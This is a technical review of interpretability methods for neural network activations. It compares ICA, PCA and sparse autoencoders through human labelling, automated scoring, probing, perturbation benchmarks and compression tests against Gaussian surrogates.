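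ICA and SAEs find related but different directions. Liu and Han matched each component's writing direction with the most similar SAE decoder direction in the same layer, and most matches were moderate. For a GPT-2 component that responds to the word "after", the best-matching latent had a cosine similarity of 0.44 and was the most active latent on the component's top example. For a component that responds to "water", the best-matching latent had a similarity of only 0.10 and was inactive.

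### Can people label the components?

To test whether the components were interpretable, Liu and Han picked 50 at random from each model, excluding those that had not settled. Expert annotators looked at strong examples of each component and, if the pattern was unclear, at weaker examples and ones with the opposite sign. They then proposed a label and tested it on new prompts, some that should activate the component and some that should not. For example, the "after" component scored −22.4 on "after" in a sentence about playing outside and −1.0 on "when" in the same position.

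The annotators labelled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. Of the sampled components, 54 responded mainly to particular words and 33 to short phrases. Others responded to broader patterns, such as video-game discussion, immigration policy or the repetition of an earlier section header.

A second expert then wrote new contrasting prompts for each of the 127 high-confidence labels and scored the evidence for each label from 0 to 10. The audit supported 121 labels and partly supported the other 6, and 112 labels scored at least 8. Because the second expert knew the original labels, the audit tested whether each label was defensible, not whether another person would have arrived at it independently.

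Neither audit had annotators label principal components or random directions as a control, though the study uses both in other comparisons. The result is therefore good evidence that people can label most ICA components, but not that ICA's choice of rotation made them easier to label. This matters because, in the test by Bolukbasi and colleagues, both annotators found a pattern for most random directions in BERT. Liu and Han's procedure is more demanding, so fewer random directions would probably pass it, but nobody knows how many. A fair test would mix ICA components with principal components and the axes of a whitened random rotation, without telling annotators which was which.

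The published labels allow a rough comparison between the near-Gaussian components and the rest. Ten of the 150 components had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, which made them nearly Gaussian relative to the rest of the sample. The annotators left six of these unlabelled, gave three a low-confidence label and gave one a high-confidence label. Of the other 140, they gave 126 a high-confidence label and left only 2 unlabelled. The annotators evidently did not find a pattern in every component, and they had more difficulty with the near-Gaussian ones. But ten components is a small group, and the annotators could see each component's kurtosis, which may have influenced them.

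Even a well-supported label may describe only half of a unit's behavior. An ICA component's reading can be positive or negative, and Liu and Han note that the two signs may need different labels. Their audit covered only the sign with the strongest example, so a component with a high-confidence label could still be polysemantic, responding to one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative.

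### Heavy tails and short contexts

High kurtosis may partly indicate that a concept is easy to spot. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text a component needs by feeding the model only the last token of an example, then the last two, and so on up to eleven. They recorded the shortest input for which the component was again among the 15 strongest components and had the correct sign, and averaged this length over about 20 strong examples.

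Components with higher kurtosis needed less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. The components with the heaviest tails tended to respond to a single word or surface form, such as "after" (excess kurtosis 298). Components that depend on broader context usually had lighter tails. For example, the component for a reference back to one of two recent alternatives needed 8.6 tokens on average and had an excess kurtosis of 9.8.

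This may be one reason people and language models find heavy-tailed units easier to explain, because the trigger is visible in the top examples. Liu and Han treat the link only as a correlation. If it holds more widely, ranking units by kurtosis would favour words and spelling over the more abstract concepts researchers may care about most.

### More features than dimensions

ICA returns at most one component per dimension, which Liu and Han call its main algorithmic limit. If a layer has more features than dimensions, linear readings can't isolate the features, so more components alone wouldn't solve the problem.

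Take the earlier example of three features in a plane, with writing directions 120 degrees apart. A reading vector $\mathbf{r}$ that responds only to feature 1 must satisfy

$$\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}_2 = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}_3 = 0.$$

But $\mathbf{d}_2$ and $\mathbf{d}_3$ point along different lines, so they span the plane and the only vector perpendicular to both is zero, which responds to no feature. The same argument applies to the other two features. Both rows of an invertible linear map are nonzero here, so each of its coordinates must respond to at least two features. Whitening, PCA and ICA all produce linear maps, so none of them can give a coordinate that responds to only one feature.

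The effect grows with the number of features. If a 512-dimensional layer had 4,096 features, and any 512 of their directions were linearly independent, a linear reading could be exactly zero for at most 511 features and would respond to at least 3,585. Most of these responses might be too small to matter, so a rotation could still isolate some features approximately.

Kurtosis can't even be used to identify the feature directions in the three-feature example. If each feature has excess kurtosis $\kappa$, a reading in any direction has excess kurtosis $\kappa/2$, because the three features' contributions have the same sum in every direction. Skewness would be highest along each of the three feature directions, but ICA's axes must be at right angles after whitening, so at most one could line up with a feature.

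Learning the writing directions is a separate problem from reading the features. Wang and Seigal explain that when there are more sources than dimensions, knowing the mixing matrix is not enough to recover the sources, but the data may still determine the matrix. If the sources are independent and none is Gaussian, the data determine the matrix as long as no two writing directions lie along the same line. The three features above meet this condition on directions.

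If even one source is Gaussian, the data may not determine the directions along which the sources are written. Wang and Seigal show that sources written along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) can produce exactly the same data as sources written along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). In $d$ dimensions, however, the data determine almost every choice of up to $d(d-1)/2$ directions, even with one Gaussian source. For a layer of 512 neurons, that limit is 130,816 directions. This result assumes fully independent sources and unlimited data, so it shows what is possible in principle.

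Once the directions are known, sparsity makes it possible to recover the features' strengths. In the three-feature example, the three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation vector unchanged. Many sets of strengths therefore fit any given vector. If strengths can't be negative, the set with the smallest total has at least one strength of zero. When each feature is independently active on 10% of tokens, this set is correct on 99.9% of tokens and wrong only when all three features are active.

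Bricken and colleagues note that in larger layers, finding the sparsest solution exactly is computationally intractable in the worst case. They chose the SAE partly because its encoder needs only one simple step. The network itself has to read features with similarly simple operations, and they worried that a more powerful method might recover features the network could not use.

### Correlated concepts

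Even with enough dimensions, ICA can't isolate correlated features exactly. It first whitens the data, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated, and any later rotation keeps them uncorrelated. If legal vocabulary and formal style tend to occur together, no such rotation can give each its own coordinate.

The error grows with the correlation between features. Suppose two features $a_1$ and $a_2$ have variance one and a correlation of 0.5. The closest pair of uncorrelated coordinates is $1.12a_1-0.30a_2$ and $1.12a_2-0.30a_1$. An increase in $a_2$ then lowers the first coordinate 27% as much as an equal increase in $a_1$ raises it. With a correlation of 0.1, the figure is 5%. Weak correlations therefore distort any one pair only slightly, though small errors from many features could add up.

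Features can also be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) replaces independence with a weaker condition, pairwise mean independence, under which knowing one source's value doesn't change the average of another. The sources must then meet conditions beyond non-Gaussianity for the answer to be unique. Another approach, which *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) traces to Jean-François Cardoso, assumes independence between groups of sources but allows dependence within each group. This might suit families of related concepts, but it aims to find the space each family occupies and leaves open the choice of axes inside it.

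### Concepts that a layer merges

Neurons can respond to several concepts for reasons other than superposition, as the earlier toy model by Bricken and colleagues showed for a single on-off neuron. The effect is general and comes from cross-entropy, the standard training loss for language models, which penalizes a model more when it gives less probability to the correct next token.

Suppose that $n$ equally common features each predict a different token, and that a layer can only sort them into groups of sizes $g_1, g_2, \dots$. Within a group of size $g$, the best the model can do is to give each token a probability of $1/g$, for a loss of $\ln g$. The average loss is therefore

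$$L = \sum_k \frac{g_k}{n}\ln g_k.$$

For four features, two groups of 2 have a lower loss than groups of 1 and 3, as in the toy model. Because $g\ln g$ rises faster and faster as $g$ grows, equal groups always give the lowest loss. With 100 features and ten groups, the loss is 2.3 for ten polysemantic groups of ten features each, and 4.1 for nine monosemantic groups plus one group containing the other 91 features.

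Bricken and colleagues hoped to avoid polysemantic neurons by training networks without superposition. They made activity increasingly sparse, until only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable, and the researchers came to see the approach as unworkable for language models.

Merging is a different obstacle from having more features than dimensions. If two concepts produce exactly the same activation vector, the layer has lost the difference between them, and neither a rotation nor a sparse dictionary can recover it. Training an SAE creates less pressure to merge concepts, because it minimizes squared error. Bricken and colleagues note that a monosemantic code can do as well as a polysemantic one under that loss, and sometimes better.

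## How do neurons, rotations and sparse dictionaries score against one another?

Sparse dictionaries usually score higher than neurons and principal components, whether the test is to explain a unit or to use one. ICA comes closer to them. It matched an SAE in one layer of the best-known early comparison, and in a later test it beat public SAEs when the experimenter could change only a few units. The rankings depend heavily on each test's method of choosing units and its measure of success.

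### How autointerpretability works

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, compared an SAE with four other choices of units. They needed to score hundreds of units, so they used an automated procedure that OpenAI researchers had introduced earlier that year. One language model explains when a unit is active, and another tries to predict the unit's activity from the explanation alone:

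1. Record the unit's activity on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and rescale it to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activity, show five of them to GPT-4 with the activity on each token, and ask for an explanation.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5, along with five more high-activity fragments and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activity on every token.
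4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. This is the autointerpretability score.

The procedure skips a unit if its activity varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments.

The scores are often modest. Of the first five latents in layer 1, the one for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55 and the one for legal terms scored 0.19. A third latent, which GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so its explanation was useless.

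Mixing high-activity and random fragments can make a vague explanation score well. Suppose a unit's activity averages 8 in passages full of numbers and 2 in random text, with a standard deviation of 2 from token to token within each group. If the explanation is "passages full of numbers", GPT-3.5 might predict one constant value for the first group and a lower one for the second. The correlation would be 3/√(3² + 2²), or 0.83, even though the explanation doesn't predict which tokens within a passage activate the unit.

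Using only random fragments avoids this problem, but a rare unit may hardly fire in so little text. When Cunningham and colleagues tried this as a check, all the scores fell, but the SAE stayed ahead, especially in the early layers.

### The 2023 comparison

In their main test, Cunningham and colleagues compared an SAE with 1,024 latents to the neuron basis, random directions, PCA and ICA. They used the residual stream of Pythia-70M, which has six layers and 512 dimensions, and scored 150 units per method in each layer. They published the averages as a chart, without printed values.

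The SAE was clearly ahead in the early layers, but its lead shrank with depth. ICA, the best of the four alternatives, scored about as well as the SAE in layer 4, and in the final layer the SAE was barely ahead of the other methods. The neuron basis did no better than random directions, as we would expect in the residual stream, where the architecture doesn't favor any particular axes.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the lead may shrink because SAEs work less well in later layers, or because the scoring misses what later units do. The scoring gives GPT-4 only the text that activates a unit, while many units near the output are easier to explain by the tokens they promote. For example, one latent in the final layer promotes closing parentheses, and it fires inside dates, acronyms and phrases that have little else in common.

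Dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions had average interpretability scores similar to those of larger dictionaries, so the SAE's advantage didn't come from having more units than dimensions. The larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, though.

In MLP layers, many SAE latents were more interpretable than neurons, but in a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to be scored.

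### Were the baselines at a disadvantage?

Apart from its direction, an SAE latent has the advantage of a threshold. It subtracts this threshold from its reading and sets negative results to zero, which removes weak interference. In the earlier example with two neurons and two features, reading along $\mathbf{d}_1$ gives 1 for feature 1 and 0.6 for feature 2. Subtracting 0.6 and applying ReLU gives 0.4 for feature 1, 0 for feature 2 and 1 when both are active. The latent is now active only when feature 1 is, even though its direction still overlaps with feature 2.

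To test whether sparsity explained the SAE's lead, Cunningham and colleagues kept only the $K$ most active PCA or ICA directions on each token, setting $K$ to the average number of active latents in an SAE. This closed only a small part of the gap, so the SAE's directions must also have mattered.

Negative readings were set to zero for the neuron basis and the random directions, which seems to make the comparison fairer because SAE latents are never negative. But the sign of a residual-stream direction is arbitrary, and both sides can carry information. In the two-feature example, the second principal component is 0.447 when only feature 1 is active and −0.447 when only feature 2 is. Setting the negative side to zero leaves a unit that responds only to feature 1, so the unit looks more monosemantic even though the basis has lost its best detector for feature 2.

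Clipping can also remove the only values worth explaining. The component for the word "after" that Liu and Han found in GPT-2 is about −22 on that word, so clipping would set it to zero on the very word it detects. Clipping could therefore raise or lower a baseline's score, depending on the unit.

A weak fit may have been a bigger handicap for ICA. Liu and Han point out that Cunningham and colleagues used an off-the-shelf implementation of FastICA. In Liu and Han's own tests on GPT-2, FastICA usually failed to converge without row normalization. If the same happened in Pythia-70M, some of the ICA units came from rotations that hadn't converged, and a better fit might have reduced the SAE's lead further. A shortage of data probably wasn't the main problem, since Cunningham and colleagues fitted ICA to about 4 million residual-stream vectors, four times as many as Liu and Han later used per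 layer.

### Automatic scores for image models

Researchers can test units in image models without written explanations. In a standard task, participants see nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it. They then choose which of two new images also activates the unit strongly. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and participants should do better when the unit has a clear visual theme.

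Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the participants with an automatic index. The index is the average similarity between the five images that activate a unit most, measured with a second neural network. The similarity measure predicted people's choices moderately well for neurons in the early layers of a ResNet50, a common image classifier, scoring up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did worse in later layers, so the main comparison used only an early layer with 256 neurons, in a ResNet50 trained on small photographs.

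K-means produced the best units. It sorts activation vectors into $K$ groups and uses the centre of each group as a unit. These units had an average index of −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best SAE (higher is better, and the scale is arbitrary). K-means also beat neurons, PCA, ICA and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which rebuilds activations from non-negative amounts of non-negative directions. The SAE beat the neurons. Using 128, 256 or 512 groups made little difference.

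This is weaker evidence than a test with people, because nobody judged the K-means or SAE units. The index also seems to favour K-means. The five activation vectors nearest a group's centre are necessarily close to one another, so their images are likely to look alike. The five vectors furthest along a direction can still differ in every other dimension.

However, the K-means units' advantage over neurons didn't depend entirely on the top images, because they also beat neurons in an automated version of the standard task that used images that activated the units moderately. The gain was largest when the automated judge compared colours and smaller when it compared object categories, so many of the clearer themes may have been simple ones. Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between K-means units and neurons in untrained networks.

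They also tried simple rotations. For each pair of neurons, they rescaled the two activities to equal variance and added them, which amounts to measuring activity along the direction halfway between the two axes. Most sums scored lower than the better neuron of the pair, but a sizeable minority scored higher. Neurons that already had a high index gained least from being paired.

### Judgements by people

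In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues recruited 481 people to do the standard task in three experiments. They tested 80 neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and a matching dictionary element for each neuron.

In the original task, participants could sometimes succeed without recognizing what activated the unit. For example, if the strongly activating images all showed vehicles and the weakly activating ones all showed monkeys, participants could choose correctly just by ruling out the monkey. The second and third experiments therefore used weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories.

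| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Dictionary elements did better each time, and in ResNet50 the gap was almost twice as large in the experiment with matched categories. In ResNet50 the dictionary elements influenced the classifier's decisions about as much as the neurons did, and in VGG16 slightly more, so the improvement didn't come from choosing directions that the network ignores.

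In both models, dictionary elements were easier to recognize in deeper layers, while neurons showed no reliable trend. Cunningham and colleagues found that the SAE's lead shrank with depth in Pythia-70M. The two studies differ in almost every respect, so comparing them doesn't show which pattern is typical, but it suggests that dictionaries' advantage need not shrink with depth.

The choice of units also changed the ranking of the models. ResNet50 and VGG16 were about equally interpretable when judged by their neurons, but ResNet50 was ahead when judged by its dictionary elements. ResNet50's dictionary elements were also less aligned with single neurons, so an analysis of neurons may have missed more of its structure than of VGG16's.

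The dictionaries in this study were much smaller than a typical SAE's. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most and used NMF to describe the whole layer's activity on those images with ten directions. They then kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. The experiments show that the images that most activate a neuron can usually be used to find a clearer direction than the neuron itself. They didn't test how interpretable a dictionary for the whole layer would be, and they didn't include PCA or ICA.

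Comparisons that use human raters are smaller for language models. Bricken and colleagues also found dictionary latents much more interpretable than neurons, but a single author rated all 162 units, as Colin and colleagues note.

### Separating labelled concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, used labelled text instead of explanations. For each unit, they compared the distribution of its activity across concepts, such as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. With $k$ concepts and distributions $f_1,\dots,f_k$, the unit's separability is

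$$D=\sqrt{\frac{H\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i\right)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}},$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, in bits. The score is 0 if the unit behaves identically for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. The score for a layer is the average over its units.

One study compared the hidden-state coordinates of Gemma 2 2B with the latents of two public SAEs. The smaller SAE has about 16,000 latents, of which 116 are active on a typical token. The larger has about 65,000, with 93 active.

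| Labelled data | Coordinates | Smaller SAE | Larger SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The SAEs score higher on every dataset, but the score measures separability rather than monosemanticity. A unit with a different activity level for each of four parts of speech would score 1 even though it responds to all four, while one that fired at a single strength on every noun and on nothing else would score only 0.64.

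Fereidouni and colleagues handle the second case by setting the score to 1 whenever all of a unit's activity belongs to one concept. This is reasonable for a good noun detector, but it also gives a 1 to a latent that fires on only a few tokens that happen to be nouns. Coordinates of the hidden state are almost never exactly zero, so the rule almost never applies to them. If 30% of the smaller SAE's latents got a 1 this way and the rest scored no better than the coordinates, the average for parts of speech would be 0.54, which matches the SAE's actual score. The true share could be much lower, but we can't rule out 30% from the averages alone.

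A second measure gives a similar result. For each concept, Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 units with the highest average activity. Across the four parts of speech, about 38% of these units were on all four lists when the units were coordinates, compared with 18% when they came from the smaller SAE. Outlier channels could explain some of the difference, because a coordinate that is large on every token would appear on every list.

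Both measures depend on which concepts someone has labelled, a limitation that Filus and Pokuciński point out for the separability score. A unit could separate nouns from verbs perfectly and still respond to several unrelated things that the labels don't cover.

### Predicting a concept from a few units

Sparse probing tests how well a concept can be detected from a few units. SAEBench (2025), a public set of tests for SAEs, includes a version. For a topic such as world news, the test averages each unit's activity over each article. It then picks the $k$ units whose averages differ most between world news and other articles, and trains a linear classifier on those units alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new articles.

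Earlier SAEBench evaluations mainly compared SAEs with PCA. Liu and Han added ICA and tested two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base on eight datasets. They split each PCA or ICA component into two units, one for positive values and one for negative, so the classifier could use either one.

The results are reported as curves over $k$. ICA was competitive with the public SAEs in all three models and consistently beat PCA. It also beat ITDA, which builds a sparse dictionary without training a neural network. In layer 12 of Gemma, the comparison included SAEs whose latents are ordered so that the first part of the dictionary can be used alone. These smaller dictionaries scored below ICA, so having few units doesn't by itself explain why ICA did well.

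The test may have put PCA at a disadvantage. If it ranks units by the raw difference in average activity, it favours components with large variance. A component with a standard deviation of 10 and a difference of 1 would rank above one with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a difference of 0.9, although the second separates the topics far better. ICA avoids this problem because its components all have variance one.

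The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of ICA's choice of rotation, because ICA whitens the data and PCA doesn't. In Sarawatula and Klindt's experiments, whitening alone improved the accuracy of single SAE latents by about five percentage points. Testing a whitened random rotation would show how much of ICA's lead over PCA comes from whitening.

### Changing a concept through a few units

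A unit can help predict a concept without being a good way to change it. Targeted probe perturbation, another SAEBench test, starts with one linear classifier for each topic. For a topic such as world news, it sets the $N$ units most associated with that topic to zero, rebuilds the activation vector and runs all the classifiers again. A good set of units lowers the world-news score and leaves the others nearly unchanged.

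Liu and Han compared ICA with public SAEs on two datasets. ICA did better in all three models when $N$ was small or moderate. Its effect on the target topic grew quickly over the first few units, while its side effects stayed comparatively small. With larger $N$, the SAEs matched ICA and sometimes did better. The test didn't include PCA, so it doesn't show whether other rotations would do as well as ICA.

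Liu and Han attribute the reversal to the number of units available. In Gemma, ICA has at most 2,304 components, or 4,608 units when each component is split into its positive and negative sides. Removing 500 units takes out about 11% of that basis, compared with 3% of a dictionary with 16,384 latents, so side effects are harder to avoid. They also warn against relying on this test alone, citing a 2026 audit in which David Chanin found that the test's results can depend on the settings.

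Fereidouni and colleagues compared how well SAE latents and the model's own coordinates can be used to remove a concept. They measured the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others, and did the same for the model's confidence. When they set the relevant units to zero, the SAE did better in only 19 of 40 comparisons.

The SAE had an advantage only when they weakened the relevant units instead of silencing them completely. Their method estimates the probability that a unit's level of activity belongs to the target concept and reduces the activity by that fraction. With this method, the SAE did better in 38 of 40 comparisons. With an older method, which weakens each unit according to how well it detects the concept, the SAE did better in all 40.

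Cunningham and colleagues found that sparse dictionaries had a similar advantage over PCA. They gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store, and Alice gave a snack to", where the model should continue with "Bob". They then replaced the activity of selected units in layer 11, in an order chosen by an algorithm, with values from a sentence that used a different name. The SAE needed fewer replacements than PCA to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the other sentence. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

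The SAE couldn't fully match the target predictions because its reconstruction loses some information. Sparser dictionaries left a larger difference. In Pythia-70M, replacing the layer 2 activations with an SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity on test text (lower is better) from 25 to 40. A full set of principal components would have left it at 25.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest alone

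*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an experimenter can change one fact about something without changing related facts. In one example, Llama2-7B reads a prompt asking which continent Paris is in, and the experimenter replaces the values of the units for "continent" with their values from a text about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". With the same replacement, it should still answer "French" when asked which language people speak in Paris.

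The cause score is how often the intended attribute changes correctly, and the isolation score is how often the other attributes stay the same. The final score is their average. Huang and colleagues tested the methods on cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. They made the changes in the residual stream at the last token of the name and reported the best layer for each method.

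PCA and the SAE learn their units without labels, so Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to choose the units that best predicted each attribute. The SAE had 16,384 latents for 4,096 dimensions. Several other methods learned from examples of the correct answer after a replacement:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA with a classifier | 39.5% | 39.1% |
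| SAE with a classifier | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Choose coordinates, using correct answers | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Same, also trained to preserve other attributes | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Learn a subspace, using correct answers | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Same, also trained to preserve other attributes | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The SAE beat PCA by eight or nine percentage points, and PCA did no better than replacing everything. But both unsupervised methods scored lower than a replacement that changed nothing, which would have a cause score near zero and an isolation score near 100%, for a final score of about 50%.

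The method of choosing units mattered as much as the units themselves. Ordinary coordinates selected using correct answers scored higher than the SAE. A fair comparison would select SAE latents the same way. The SAE also had to reconstruct the activation vector, and reconstruction errors can change attributes that should stay the same.

The best method was a learned rotation. It finds perpendicular directions for each attribute and replaces the coordinates along them. Its most successful version needed only about 4% of the dimensions, but that is still around 160 directions for one attribute. So a rotation can partly separate attributes when it is trained on the right answers, even though PCA doesn't find that rotation. This doesn't show that any single direction in the subspace is monosemantic.

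Some attributes may not be separable by any of these methods. Country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, as were latitude and longitude, while language and continent were easier to separate. A low score can therefore result from how the model stores the facts, and not only from a poor choice of units.

### Why the rankings differ

Autointerpretability tests use a random sample of units, while probing and perturbation tests use the best ones, so the two kinds of test can rank a basis and a dictionary in opposite orders. Suppose half of a basis's 2,304 units are monosemantic, but only 10% of a dictionary's 16,384 latents are. The basis would score higher on a random sample, but the dictionary could score higher when the best unit is selected for each concept, because it has 1,638 monosemantic units and the basis has 1,152. Adding latents can therefore improve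 a dictionary's probing results without raising its average autointerpretability score.

A large dictionary can also spread a concept across many latents. If five latents each cover a fifth of the tokens about finance, removing the best one leaves most of the concept in place. An ICA component that covers all those tokens would do better when the experimenter can remove only one unit. An experimenter who can remove more units can remove all five SAE latents, which may have fewer side effects. This fits the reversal that Liu and Han found, though they didn't test it directly.

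PCA would score differently on the same data under each treatment of signs, because the treatment affects how many units a rotation has and how selective they look. In the two-feature example, splitting the second principal component into its positive and negative parts gives two units, each responding to one feature except when both are active. Clipping keeps only one of these units. Keeping the component's sign preserves all the information but gives a single polysemantic unit.

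A basis can also do well at prediction but badly at intervention. In that example, a weighted sum of both principal components recovers feature 1 exactly, so PCA would do perfectly on a probing test with two units. But setting both components to zero would also delete feature 2, so PCA would fail the perturbation test. Probing can therefore distinguish between rotations only when $k$ is small.

The scores also depend on how broad the tested concepts are. Liu and Han compared units on a sentence about someone visiting a bank to deposit a check and withdraw cash. One ICA component stayed active across the words about money, whereas the SAE's latents mostly peaked on one token or a short phrase. Broad units suit probing and perturbation tests that use news topics, because those tests average activity over whole articles. Autointerpretability is scored on token-by-token predictions, which suits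 units with a visible trigger. ICA might therefore lose some of its advantage in a perturbation test that used single words instead of topics.

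## How can compression test a proposed set of features?

If a set of features captures real structure in a layer's activations, it should allow a shorter description of them. Among all data with a given covariance matrix, Gaussian data take the most bits to describe with a given squared error. If a sparse dictionary describes the activations in fewer bits than Gaussian data with the same covariance would need at the same error, it captures structure beyond covariance. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) came close to running this test, but its Gaussian data didn't have the same covariance as the activations.

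### The Gaussian limit

To describe an activation vector in a finite number of bits, we usually have to accept some error. The rate is the smallest average number of bits per vector that keeps the average squared error within a chosen limit. For Gaussian data, the best code works along the principal components. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$, and $\theta$ is the largest squared error we accept on any one component, the rate is

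$$R = \sum_i \max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\lambda_i}{\theta}\right).$$

A component whose variance $\lambda_i$ is below $\theta$ takes no bits, because replacing it with its mean leaves a squared error of only $\lambda_i$. For the other components, each extra bit halves the typical error, which divides the squared error by four. The total squared error is $\sum_i \min(\lambda_i,\theta)$.

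At a given squared error, Gaussian data take at least as many bits to encode as any other data with the same covariance. The best code for Gaussian data is equivalent to shrinking each component and adding Gaussian noise. Doing the same to other data gives the same squared error, because the error depends only on second moments. The number of bits is the entropy of the noisy result minus the entropy of the noise. The noisy result has the same covariance in both cases, and a Gaussian distribution has the highest entropy for a given covariance, so the other data need no more bits.

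The gap can be large. In the example with two neurons and two features, the principal components have variances of 0.144 and 0.036. For a Gaussian surrogate, an error of 0.018 (10% of the total variance) corresponds to $\theta = 0.009$. The first component then takes ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits and the second takes ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit, for a total of 3 bits. But the real layer has only four possible states. Each feature is usually inactive, so stating whether it is active takes 0.47 bits on average. Both features together take 0.94 bits, less than a third of the Gaussian rate, with no error.

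The limit assumes that we encode many vectors together. A simpler PCA code that rounds each component separately needs about a quarter of a bit more per component than the limit at high accuracy. A sparse code that beats this simpler code by less than that might not beat the limit.

### Counting bits

A sparse code must record which latents are active as well as how active they are. Suppose 10 of a dictionary's 4,096 latents are active on each token, and we record the strength of each active latent in 8 bits. There are about $2^{98}$ ways to choose 10 latents from 4,096, so identifying them takes about 98 bits. Their strengths take another 80, for a total of 178. A PCA code that records 64 components at 4 bits each takes 256 bits.

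Some studies use a simpler count. For a dictionary of the same size, *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) allows 12 bits for each active latent's index, since $2^{12}$ is 4,096. That would bring our total to 200 bits. The extra 22 bits are unnecessary because they record the order in which we list the ten latents, which doesn't affect the reconstruction.

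These totals are comparable only if both codes have the same error. PCA could also reach 178 bits by using 2.8 bits for each component instead of 4, which would multiply the squared error within those 64 components by about five. If the sparse code's error is larger than PCA's at 178 bits, PCA is the better code.

The receiver also needs the dictionary. If the layer has 512 dimensions and we store each number in 16 bits, the dictionary takes 4,096 × 512 × 16, or about 34 million bits. Spread over a million activation vectors, that adds 34 bits to each, and the sparse code is still shorter than PCA's, at 212 bits. Over 100,000 vectors it adds 336 bits, which makes the sparse code much longer than PCA's. PCA's 64 directions add only half a bit per vector in the first case and five in the second. Counting the dictionary matters because a large enough dictionary could memorize the data. Measuring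 the error on vectors held out of training also guards against this.

Counting active units alone can be misleading. Delisle and Tan compared SAEs with two PCA codes, allowing 64 coefficients for each method. One PCA code always used the 64 components after the first, while the other used whichever 64 were largest on each token. The table shows how much of the variance outside the first component each method left unexplained in four of their nine models:

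| Model | Fixed components | Largest components on each token | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59% | 47% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 43% | 21% |

The SAE had the lowest error in all nine models, but it used more bits. If a dictionary has 16,384 latents, identifying 64 active ones takes about 600 bits. With 8 bits for each strength, the SAE would need about 1,112 bits, compared with 512 for the fixed components. With the same number of bits as the SAE, PCA could record more than twice as many components. The comparison is good evidence that SAEs need fewer coefficients, but it doesn't show that they need fewer bits.

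### Testing against surrogates

A code that can choose different components for each token may look good even on data without any features. Suppose that 768 coordinates are independent, each with a standard normal distribution. A fixed set of 64 coordinates accounts for 8% of the variance, but the 64 largest on each token account for about 39%. Delisle and Tan's finding that the largest components do better than fixed ones is therefore not, by itself, evidence of sparse features.

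We can allow for this by fitting the same learner to real activations and to Gaussian surrogates:

1. Set aside some of the real activation vectors, and estimate the mean and covariance from the rest.
2. Generate many surrogate datasets with that mean and covariance, each the same size as the real one, and set aside part of each in the same way.
3. Train the same kind of dictionary on every dataset, with the same range of sizes and sparsity settings.
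4. Plot bits against error on the held-out vectors, and read off the number of bits each dataset needs at one chosen error. If all the dictionaries have the same size, the number of active latents is a reasonable substitute.
5. Rank the real dataset among the surrogates.

The ranking gives a p-value, the probability that the real dataset would rank so well if it were another surrogate. *Statistical Testing on Directed Graphs by Surrogate Data Generation* (2026) uses the same step for a different kind of data. If the real dataset ranks $r$-th when pooled with $L$ surrogates, the p-value is $r/(L+1)$. With 19 surrogates, the p-value reaches 0.05 only if the real activations need fewer bits than every surrogate. Testing several layers requires a stricter threshold. Keeping an overall level of 0.05 across 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction would take at least 239 surrogates per layer, which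 would mean training many SAEs.

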